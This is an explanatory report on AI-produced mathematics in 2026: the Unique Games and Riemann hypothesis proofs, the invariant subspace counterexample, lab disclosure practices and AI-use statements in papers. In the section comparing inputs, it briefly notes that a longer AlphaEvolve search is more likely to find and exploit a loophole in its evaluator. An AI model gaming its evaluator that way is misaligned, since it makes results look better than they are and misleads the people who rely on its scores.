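The conjecture had many known consequences. One concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. Companion papers in the release prove this and several similar consequences without using the conjecture.

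#### What the model was given

The Unique Games group is one of the few with a published reasoning summary. Its file name refers to the hardness of beating a standard approximation method, the subject of the companion results, so the summary may reveal little about how the model proved the conjecture itself. The wording of the prompt matters more here than for most problems, because many experts doubted that the conjecture was true. An instruction to prove it would have indicated which side to work on.

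The dates suggest that the result involved work beyond the three hours of thinking. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a leading expert on the conjecture, began to receive messages on 11 September that OpenAI had a proof. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 23 September. If the rumour was accurate, at least 12 days passed between the discovery and the finished paper, and another 13 before its release. Some of that time may have been spent waiting, but there was plenty of time to check, rewrite and formalise the proof.

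Minzer, who had worked in the area for seven years, and two graduate students had just proved a related but weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. They posted their unpolished 95-page paper on 14 September to avoid being overtaken, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The paper appeared nine days before the date on OpenAI's manuscript, but the rumours had begun three days before the paper was posted, so the model probably did not start from it.

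#### What Lean checked and what readers found

OpenAI released a Lean certificate for the group. On 7 October, Aaronson (2026) cited it in *The Mathocalypse* as a reason to be "pretty sure" of the proof, though it seemed to him that people had so far understood hardly any of the proofs in the release.

He also published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper drew on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not apply, and its citations were often irrelevant. She asked GPT-6 Astra what one central component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

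The mathematics impressed Moshkovitz more than the writing did. Proofs in this area usually replace each variable with a long coded string, then test a few of its symbols to see whether it is a valid code for some value. Researchers had mostly relied on a few such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz reported that the model had used neither and had invented "a completely new bizarre code", built by a complicated recursive construction. Her account is stronger evidence of originality than the theorem alone, because she knew which approaches people had already tried. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, based on half-spaces.

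## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The human contribution matters much more here than in most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt to a single agent. Alpöge chose the approach himself and worked on it with the model for weeks.

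Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeta function's zeros, apart from the well-understood exceptions, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that this gives the best possible control over the error in the count of primes. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same statement for all Dirichlet L-functions.

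### A proof published only in Lean

Alpöge released a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, totaling about 17 million lines, but no paper. He wrote that a prose version of more than 250,000 pages existed, but that publishing such unreadable "slop" would be wrong. The first theorem in the prose version began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

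The lack of a paper mattered less than it would have a year earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

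Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent only ran the checkers, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work, so using Claude to check Claude's proof is less circular than it may seem.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the new version proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a reading edition, and that the short edition passed all his checks. The original was more than 200 times as long as necessary, so its length is a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics was.

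### Claude's first attempt

Alpöge had already used Claude for several other results. In July 2026 he announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Quanta Magazine reports that in August he announced a result on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a nearly 100-page paper that Claude helped write and that one geometer found very badly written.

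Claude had also tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, when someone at Anthropic asked it to and reportedly contributed little afterwards except encouragement. Claude failed but improved a known bound, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the request. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, then reviewed the work to see what was new. The November proof started from a different idea, which came from OpenAI.

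### The idea from OpenAI's release

The best-known theorem in OpenAI's October release was the zero-free strip, but Alpöge took more from a lesser argument in it about Siegel zeros. A stronger result published alongside that argument made its conclusion redundant. Alpöge wrote that he immediately recognised the argument as a version of a method by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, with one ingredient missing.

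Stepanov's method applies to a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved decades ago. This relative is about the number of solutions an equation has modulo a prime p. For a typical equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. If p is 10,007, the equation has between 9,807 and 10,207 solutions. The Riemann hypothesis similarly limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly √x.

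To prove such a limit, Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial that vanishes (equals zero) at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 solutions. The limit is lower if the polynomial vanishes more than once at each solution, as (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3. If it vanishes ten times at each, there can be at most 100 solutions. The number of times is called the multiplicity, and the method relies on making it large.

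Mathematicians test for multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivative, so the method is hard to carry over to the primes. OpenAI's argument corresponded to multiplicity one, which gives only the weak limit. Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for higher multiplicity.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the main part of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in what he calls a toy setting, where he had a new and very short proof. This setting is apparently the simpler problem of counting solutions modulo a prime. He then steered the work to the corresponding situation for the primes, where, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

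His main example concerns theta lifts. A theta lift takes an automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, and produces another with a different group of symmetries. Using ideas from the toy setting, Alpöge and Claude applied one lift after another, with each acting as an extra unit of multiplicity. Alpöge writes that once they had reached multiplicity two this way, he knew they would succeed. Claude then proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to one million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

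*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, shows where the chain fits:

1. Chains of about √x theta lifts, together with several other large theories, give an upper bound on a sum over primes. The sum can exceed its expected value by hardly more than √x over certain long ranges.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum past this bound, so there are no such zeros.
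3. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

According to the guide, the difficulty lies in the first step, and the other two are well understood. Much of the first step uses a kind of automorphic form that Alpöge says he knows little about. He writes that for those parts he was more or less paraphrasing a summary Claude had written.

His account supports the following division of labour:

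| Contribution | Made by |
|---|---|
| Argument about Siegel zeros, released on 6 October | OpenAI |
| Recognising it as Stepanov's method with multiplicity one | Alpöge |
| Combining two ideas in the toy setting | Alpöge, with an unclear amount of help from Claude |
| Finding the corresponding situation for the primes | Alpöge |
| Using chains of theta lifts | Alpöge and Claude |
| Length of the chain | Claude |
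| Most of the technical work on the main bound | Claude |
| Lean version | Alpöge and Claude, shares not stated |

The timeline in his note covers the 41 days from OpenAI's release on 6 October to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. It shows work on the simpler problem from 19 October and the choice of which sum over primes to use on 20 October, which left less than four weeks for the rest.

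This is weak evidence for such a detailed division. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that some of the technical entries may make no sense. He had written a longer account of how they found the pieces, but a mathematician he trusted advised him to give a short timeline instead. Other specialists can't yet reconstruct the story from the note. One told Quanta Magazine, in *Transformation*, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Still, Alpöge had little reason to understate his own part, so his statement that Claude did most of the later work is more credible than it would be in a press release from the company, although he works there and plainly admires the model.

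### The model, the computing and the failed attempts

Alpöge's note does not identify the version of Claude. Häggström (2026) describes it in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* as one of Anthropic's unreleased models. The note also omits the amount of computing, the number of agents and the number of approaches that Alpöge and Claude abandoned, and neither Alpöge nor Anthropic seems to have published any of these figures since.

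Judging roughly from the proof's size, many agents probably worked in parallel, at least on the Lean version, unless ordinary programs generated much of the code. At about 15 tokens per line, 17 million lines come to some 250 million tokens. A single agent producing 100 tokens per second without pause would write about 350 million in 41 days, so it would have spent most of that time writing the final files, with little left for reasoning or failed drafts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents produced about 500 times as many tokens as the finished Riemann files contain, but the Navier–Stokes figure includes all the discarded work, so this isn't a fair comparison of compute.

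Other people besides Alpöge were involved. His note thanks 17 people by name, several of them colleagues, but doesn't describe what they did. He also mentions many nights without sleep. An estimate of the human effort would have to include these six weeks and his years of preparation. He writes that he had planned since his student days to work on the problem eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful for it.

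Publicly known failed attempts include Claude's in August and OpenAI's in September. OpenAI assigned agents to the hypothesis along with the other open Millennium problems, then moved them to Navier–Stokes after a couple of days. Counting the successful attempt, AI systems made at least three serious efforts in about four months. There may have been many more that nobody announced.

In August, Claude wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic has published a fuller record of that work than of the Riemann proof. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day timeline of the roughly eleven-day run, with verbatim excerpts from the model's reasoning. A similar document for the Riemann proof would settle much of the argument over Alpöge's role.

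### Whether Claude could have done it alone

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, calls the result amazing but objects to the widespread belief that AI solved the problem by itself. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he says that an exceptionally talented mathematician drove the process for months, and that current AI would not have succeeded without him. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who wrote that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

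The record supports Marcus's account of what happened. Alpöge says he supplied the direction at the points where a wrong choice would have wasted all the work after it. Quanta Magazine also wrote that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. "Months" fairly describes Alpöge's whole collaboration with Claude, but the timeline for this proof covers only six weeks.

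The best evidence for Marcus's claim that Claude *could not* have done it alone is the August attempt, in which Claude had almost no guidance and failed. But Anthropic may have been using a weaker model in August, and OpenAI had not yet published the argument that Alpöge started from, so one can't attribute the difference in outcome to Alpöge alone. OpenAI's September agents also had no such argument to start from, and they had only a few days. Nobody has reported giving the November model the October release and simply asking it to prove the hypothesis.

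Alpöge's guidance was also most important early on. In the later parts, he was guiding work that he could not fully check. Lean let him continue without having to trust Claude's prose or spend months learning the theory. A mathematician with good judgement about which direction to take can now get a proof that lies partly outside their own field. This seems a more useful description of the result than "AI solved it" or "a human solved it".

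Marcus also doubts that the result is technically innovative, pointing to its 250,000 pages and the lack of general lessons so far. He wrote this two days after the announcement. The short Lean version appeared three days later and would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines per page. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it takes the central bound from the Lean code without proving it. Specialists will need much longer to judge how new the ideas are.

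In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person can, though he stresses that he is no mathematician. The comparison fits the breadth of the proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is more than almost any one person knows well. The comparison fits the start of the work less well, since Alpöge did not find the link to Stepanov by searching through millions of possibilities.

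### A target named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argues that the Riemann hypothesis can't be dismissed as a problem that happened to suit AI systems. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, he writes that over three decades it was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A sceptic could still raise that objection to most of the earlier results. OpenAI's October results came from a list of about 4,000 problems, and Aletheia's four new Erdős results from 700.

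Häggström quotes Sutherland, the mathematician who later helped to verify the proof, as saying in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". Just before the announcement, the median forecast for a proof on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 2035. As recently as July, it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035. In October, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might make progress around 2050.

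Yudkowsky's argument works well against the charge of picking easy problems. Nobody could have picked the Riemann hypothesis afterwards for having turned out to be easy, and Alpöge had chosen it long before language models could do mathematics. He could still choose when to try it, and he began this attempt when he saw an approach in OpenAI's release, but human mathematicians also decide when to try a famous problem this way.

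The argument is a little weaker because the Riemann hypothesis was not the only famous target. Häggström remembered a 2019 essay using it as an example of what a future AI might prove, but when he checked, the example was P versus NP, another Millennium problem. If solving any of half a dozen problems would have counted as the warning sign, it is less surprising that one of them was solved, though it would still be very surprising given the forecasts above.

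A bigger difficulty is that Sutherland was talking about an AI that could prove the hypothesis, whereas in November an AI and an expert proved it together. Naming the target in advance removes doubts about how the problem was selected, but not about human guidance, computing or the number of attempts. Yudkowsky's conclusion about the model's capability therefore depends on the question Marcus raises, which the published record does not settle.

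Others replied that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, another prominent writer on the dangers of AI, accepted this but answered that much more efficient AI methods might then also be easier to find than people think. The proof shows that experts can badly misjudge how hard a problem is for AI systems. But it is much weaker evidence about AI research, where no equivalent of Lean can confirm that an idea is good.

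### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December, twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled another well-known question. The paper has no human author and is signed by Claude.

The question concerns linear operators, which transform vectors as a matrix does. A subspace is invariant if the operator sends every vector in it to a vector in the same subspace. For example, a rotation of three-dimensional space about a vertical axis leaves the axis and the horizontal plane invariant. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space, because every matrix has an eigenvector, a vector that it only rescales. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space, the natural infinite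 version of ordinary space, also has such a subspace that is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. Claude's paper constructs an operator that has none, so the answer is no.

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The post mentions no human involvement before the model found the argument, whereas Alpöge supplied ideas for the Riemann proof from the beginning. If this account is complete, the result is a better example than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without an expert guide. Marcus's claim was about the Riemann hypothesis, so the result would not refute it, but it would make it harder to argue that famous problems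 in general need such a guide.

Several inputs are still unknown. An instruction to look for a counterexample would have told the model which side to work on, as it might have for the unit distance conjecture. How the problem was chosen also matters, because a company might get a short counterexample by trying many open questions and publishing the one that worked. The paper's length doesn't indicate how much compute was used, since five pages could result from an hour's reasoning or from thousands of failed constructions.

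The byline doesn't settle these questions either. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic lists Claude as the author of such papers, while OpenAI puts the company's name on its results. David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a widely signed declaration on AI and authorship, told the magazine that authorship had always combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge shared the ideas with Claude and took public responsibility, but he cannot yet answer every question about the argument. Claude had the idea for the invariant subspace paper, and Anthropic's researchers are the ones who can answer for it.

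## The cases compared, and what laboratories disclose

The laboratories behind the seven results disclosed very different amounts about how they produced them. The most detailed standard for such disclosures comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the mathematicians OpenAI consulted before its October release. AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September 2026. Five of the seven results are older than that, so their laboratories could not be expected to follow the recommendations, but we can still use them to compare the disclosures.

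### How the advisory group came about

Mathematicians had been complaining about OpenAI's scholarship since August, when the company released ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the company's new model as strong at mathematics but far behind people in academic rigour. In September, shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter. According to Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, they wrote that laboratories often announced solutions in a hurry, with no time to explain the new ideas or cite earlier work.

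Hairer (2026) reports in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They decided to form an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The nine members include Martin Hairer, the physicist Edward Witten, and two of the mathematicians who had commented on the unit distance proof, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

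Members accept no payment for this work. Hairer writes that they signed nothing restricting what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He concedes that nine people can't represent the whole range of opinion in mathematics, and that the laboratories are free to ignore them.

On the day it went public, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (AGMAI) announced that the company's internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release such results and received over 600 replies. Eight days later, it published recommendations supported by what it calls "a clear plurality" of respondents, which need not be a majority.

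### What the group asks for

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that laboratories stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for laboratories that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: a preprint, peer review and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, the group wants laboratories to publish:

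- the name of the model;
- the prompts;
- a summary of the model's reasoning;
- the time taken;
- the estimated cost of the computing;
- how the laboratory came to use AI on that problem or, for a large release, how it chose the problems;
- for a large release, how many other problems of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve.

The group also asks laboratories to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, rewrite the proofs in a readable style and deposit them in repositories that no AI company controls. It wants them to formalise proofs where possible and include a file that lets readers run comparator, the tool that confirms which statement a Lean proof establishes. Such a file would have been useful in September, when readers worried that Lean had checked a weaker statement about Navier–Stokes than the one OpenAI first wrote down (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI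 Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*). Finally, the group asks laboratories to pay for the work of understanding their results and to let existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money.

The list doesn't explicitly include the number of attempts at each problem, the number of agents or the people who sorted the outputs. If a laboratory runs the same prompt 100 times at $200 per attempt and one attempt works, it could report either $200 or $20,000 and arguably comply. "Comparable difficulty" also leaves room for judgement, since a problem the model failed to solve will tend to look harder afterwards.

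### OpenAI's response

In its 6 October announcement, OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice. It did not mention the request to stop testing on closed models. It said it wants to give scientists its best models, and argued that it has to keep evaluating them on mathematics and other sciences to develop those tools faster.

This is a good reason to test a model before release, though not necessarily on famous open problems. OpenAI could use research problems with unpublished solutions, as First Proof does. But models have improved so quickly that such tests may soon be too easy, and GPT-6 Astra had already solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Open problems don't become too easy in the same way, and nobody can have leaked the answers.

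The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the release the next day. AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's "central premise" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The advisory group's position was less absolute, since it had written most of its advice assuming that the testing would continue.

A new disagreement followed three weeks later, when OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. They included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every algorithm for 3SAT must be. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups to make sense of them. It published some of the material at once, but Pearl reports that the physics group chose to withhold the AI-written version and write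 its own account of the result. OpenAI conceded that choosing the shepherds gave some people information before others.

The advisory group objected to that inequality. In a statement theHigherGeometer quotes, it said everyone should have the same access and there was "no scientific reason" for further delay once the Lean versions were complete. Its September advice had asked for both speed and readable papers, which conflicted in this case. Laboratories can avoid most of the conflict by publishing the raw output immediately and the readable paper later, although experts can then be less sure that nobody else will finish the paper first.

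### The seven cases in one table

In the table below, "partly" means the laboratory described an item without giving the text or figure itself, or gave it for only some of the results. The Erdős problems have two rows because Google DeepMind's search with Aletheia and OpenAI's unit distance proof had little in common. The Olympiad row covers only OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Case | Model | Prompts | Reasoning summary | Time | Cost | Choice of problems | Failures on comparable problems |
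|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Disclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partly | Disclosed |
| 2025 Olympiad | Partly | Partly (Google only) | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| AlphaEvolve | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Disclosed |
| Erdős: Aletheia | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
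| Erdős: unit distance | Partly | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Undisclosed | Partly | Partly | Undisclosed |
| Navier–Stokes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly |
| OpenAI's October release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Undisclosed | Partly |
| Riemann hypothesis | Partly | Undisclosed | Partly | Disclosed | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Undisclosed |

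Some of these marks are generous. OpenAI gets full credit for naming o3, although it later sold a different model under that name. The cost of the Navier–Stokes run counts as disclosed because OpenAI published the number of tokens and its executives said the bill was in the millions of dollars.

Cost is missing altogether in four of the eight rows, more often than any other item. Prompts are the only item that no laboratory disclosed in full. A missing prompt matters most where it could have contained a hint, as with the unit distance conjecture. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI at least explained that it had assigned groups of agents to both sides of the question.

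Laboratories reported failures most fully when someone else had drawn up the list of problems. Epoch AI wrote the benchmark, the Olympiad set the exam and Thomas Bloom ran the Erdős website, so anyone could work out the number of failures by subtracting the successes from the total. The AlphaEvolve researchers reported their failures even though they had chosen their own problems. The unit distance and Riemann announcements each presented one famous success, with no count of other problems tried.

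Only the last two rows date from after the advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI's October release partly covers six of the seven items and fully covers none. That is more than the company disclosed about the unit distance proof in May. Its account of Navier–Stokes, written before the group existed, was fuller, though one run is much easier to document than about 4,000 problems.

Anthropic and Levent Alpöge disclosed less about the Riemann proof than OpenAI did about either autumn release, even though the advice was seven weeks old. Alpöge explained where the idea came from and how long the work took, and for a collaboration that may be more informative than a token count. But the version of Claude, the prompts and the compute used would be easy to report, and outsiders can't reconstruct them from the proof.

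Access to the model could make up for some of these omissions by letting outsiders measure success rates and costs themselves. Epoch AI found the gap in o3's scores this way. After the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI planned to let mathematicians test its contest model, according to The Decoder. Such tests work best soon after the announcement, before the solution spreads online and enters the training data of later models.

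### Which inputs mattered most

Test-time compute probably contributed most to o3's performance, since OpenAI's two scores differed so much. At the Olympiad, Huang and Yang's scaffold raised a public model from a poor result to five solved problems, but nobody outside OpenAI and Google can tell how much of those companies' results came from their models and how much from repeated attempts. AlphaEvolve depended on the evaluators and advice that experts gave it. Aletheia's results depended most on the choice of a long list of neglected problems and on the people who discarded nearly everything the system produced.

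The three autumn results are especially hard to rank by any one input. Navier–Stokes used by far the most computing, based on what is known, and also needed researchers to move agents and ideas between groups. The October release used much less computing per problem but covered thousands of problems, so selection had more influence on which results the public saw. In the Riemann proof, an expert's choice of direction was the most important input besides the model.

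Compute replaced human guidance most clearly in Huang and Yang's experiments, where extra compute made up for the two hints they removed. Something similar happened on Navier–Stokes, where the researchers directed the work but supplied almost no mathematics. Most of the October results apparently needed neither much compute nor expert guidance.

In other cases, extra computing was no substitute for people. If AlphaEvolve's evaluator has a loophole, a longer search is more likely to find it. More attempts by Aletheia would not have established what Erdős meant by an ambiguous question. In Epoch AI's tests, repeated attempts on 56 hard Erdős problems produced no proofs, although people have not solved those problems either.

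The Riemann case is harder to classify because more than Alpöge's guidance changed between Claude's failed attempt in August and the proof in November. Computing may eventually replace that sort of guidance too.

Lean replaced a different kind of human work, the line-by-line checking of proofs. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within a day, while specialists took weeks to sort the much simpler proofs from Aletheia because they were written in ordinary prose.

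### What mathematicians disclose about their own AI use

Mathematicians who demand more openness from laboratories often say nothing about AI in their own papers. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, measured this on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers before peer review. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he looked for a statement about AI in all 152 new submissions in two fields from 14 to 18 September 2026, including papers cross-listed from other fields.

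| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Share of all 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks a third probably underestimates the true use of AI for mathematics. The true share could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the authors who made no statement used it, to 91%, if all of them did. Among the 67 papers with a statement, 79% reported mathematical use, but that rate can't be applied to the rest, because people who did not use AI have less reason to mention it. The sample also covers only the week after the Navier–Stokes news, when authors may have been thinking about AI more than usual.

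De Bie also wrote to the roughly 300 people behind the papers and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had received 33 replies by the time he published his count. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, while some refused to name the model they had used.

He advises authors to name the models they used, say which sections or theorems the models contributed to, and explain whether the models explored ideas, proved results or reviewed the work. He also wants authors to disclose money or early access from AI companies. This is less than the advisory group asks of laboratories, since it leaves out prompts, costs and failed problems. The difference seems reasonable, because a mathematician who posts a theorem is seldom advertising the model that helped with it, and most mathematicians have no record of thousands of attempts.

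According to De Bie, Springer told the editors of a journal he works for that by the end of 2026 it would require AI statements with all new submissions.

### The argument for mandatory disclosure

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to urgently start requiring detailed AI disclosures. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he bases much of his case on his experience helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI.

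Those 12 are 29% of his pile. Submissions were 50% above the expected number, so the excess was a third of the total. If his pile was typical, papers of this kind could account for most of that excess.

Six of the 12 submissions were obviously bad, but the others took more effort to detect. Experts gave one of them positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance. The conference only guarantees that referees will read the first ten pages. This rule is common in the field and easy to exploit with a machine-written paper. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They had wanted to see whether it would get past the referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model.

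SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer considers the rule so vague that it was nearly useless. Authors who broke it were rarely penalised, and few of the honest ones gave enough detail to help a referee. He concludes that the rules need to be more specific. His evidence also suggests that enforcement matters more than wording, because someone who submits a paper without reading it is unlikely to describe its origins truthfully. A detailed rule would still give organisers clearer grounds for rejecting such a paper.

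### Objections to disclosure

Kretschmer was surprised by how many of his colleagues opposed the idea. Laboratories also have a commercial objection, because prompts and scaffolds can be trade secrets and a full record of a model's reasoning could help competitors. This may be why the advisory group asks only for a summary of the reasoning. The objection is much weaker for disclosing how many problems a model failed to solve or how the laboratory chose the problems. That information might embarrass a company, but it would give competitors little help in building a better model.

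Individual mathematicians have their own reasons for secrecy. Сизов describes the fear that a laboratory could learn of their promising approach and spend tens of millions of dollars to reach the proof first. OpenAI's response to the September rumour makes this fear easy to understand. The fear is a good reason to keep unfinished work private, but it hardly applies to an AI statement in a finished paper, when the approach is already public.

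How much work disclosure takes depends on who does it. A laboratory's software can record prompts, tokens and running times automatically, but a mathematician who has talked to several models over many months may struggle to remember which model suggested what. Alpöge had Claude compile his timeline and still warned that some entries might make no sense. A statement of a few sentences, as De Bie recommends, avoids most of this work. Checking the statements takes longer. De Bie had planned to continue his survey for two weeks but stopped after one because it took so much time.

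A more principled objection, that a correct proof needs no history, is right about the theorem. Mathematicians have never had to report their abandoned drafts or the conversations that gave them an idea, and a theorem is no less true if a machine found it on the thousandth attempt. But the history matters when a company makes a claim about what its model can do, because the proof alone can't support that claim. It also matters to a referee who has time to read only ten pages and has to decide how far to trust the rest.

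Readers also can't assign credit from a proof alone. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed credit at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less weight to being first to prove a result, particularly where AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work. Hiring committees can't apply that advice unless they know how much work a proof took. The report also suggests listing each participant's role, as laboratory scientists often do, and states that authors remain responsible for their claims even after a formal check.

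## How these inputs should change the reading of a result

Whether a result should count for less because the proof took 10,000 agents, or because an expert chose the approach, depends on what the reader wants to know. The number of agents matters a great deal to a company that wants to buy a similar result, but a mathematician who wants to use the theorem can ignore it.

### Five questions and the inputs that matter for each

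One success is enough to show that AI can do something at all, whatever it cost and however many other attempts failed. The unit distance conjecture is false whether OpenAI tried ten problems or 650 before its model disproved it. A claim that AI can do something is doubtful only if the model already had the answer, from a published paper or its training data, or if a person supplied the decisive step. Even then, the result shows what people and AI can do together.

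The price of a result depends on nearly every input, including failed attempts and the time people spend sorting the outputs. To add these up, *EULER* (2026), a paper on teams of agents for mathematical discovery, prices people's time at $200 an hour and adds it to the computing cost of each task. The total includes failed runs and wrong conclusions. The paper repeats the calculation at $100 and $400 an hour.

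A single famous proof is almost no evidence that a system is reliable, however hard the problem was. To judge reliability, a reader needs to know how many similar problems the system tried, how many attempts it had at each, and how many outputs people threw away. The cost of computing matters less, provided the next user can afford it.

Readers can judge how much expert help a system needs from the prompts and from who steered the work. A prompt counts as mathematical help if it names a method, but not if it only tells the model to keep going, which a simple program could also do. The amount of computing is mostly irrelevant to this judgment, although more computing can sometimes replace a hint, as it did when Huang and Yang removed two hints from their Olympiad prompts.

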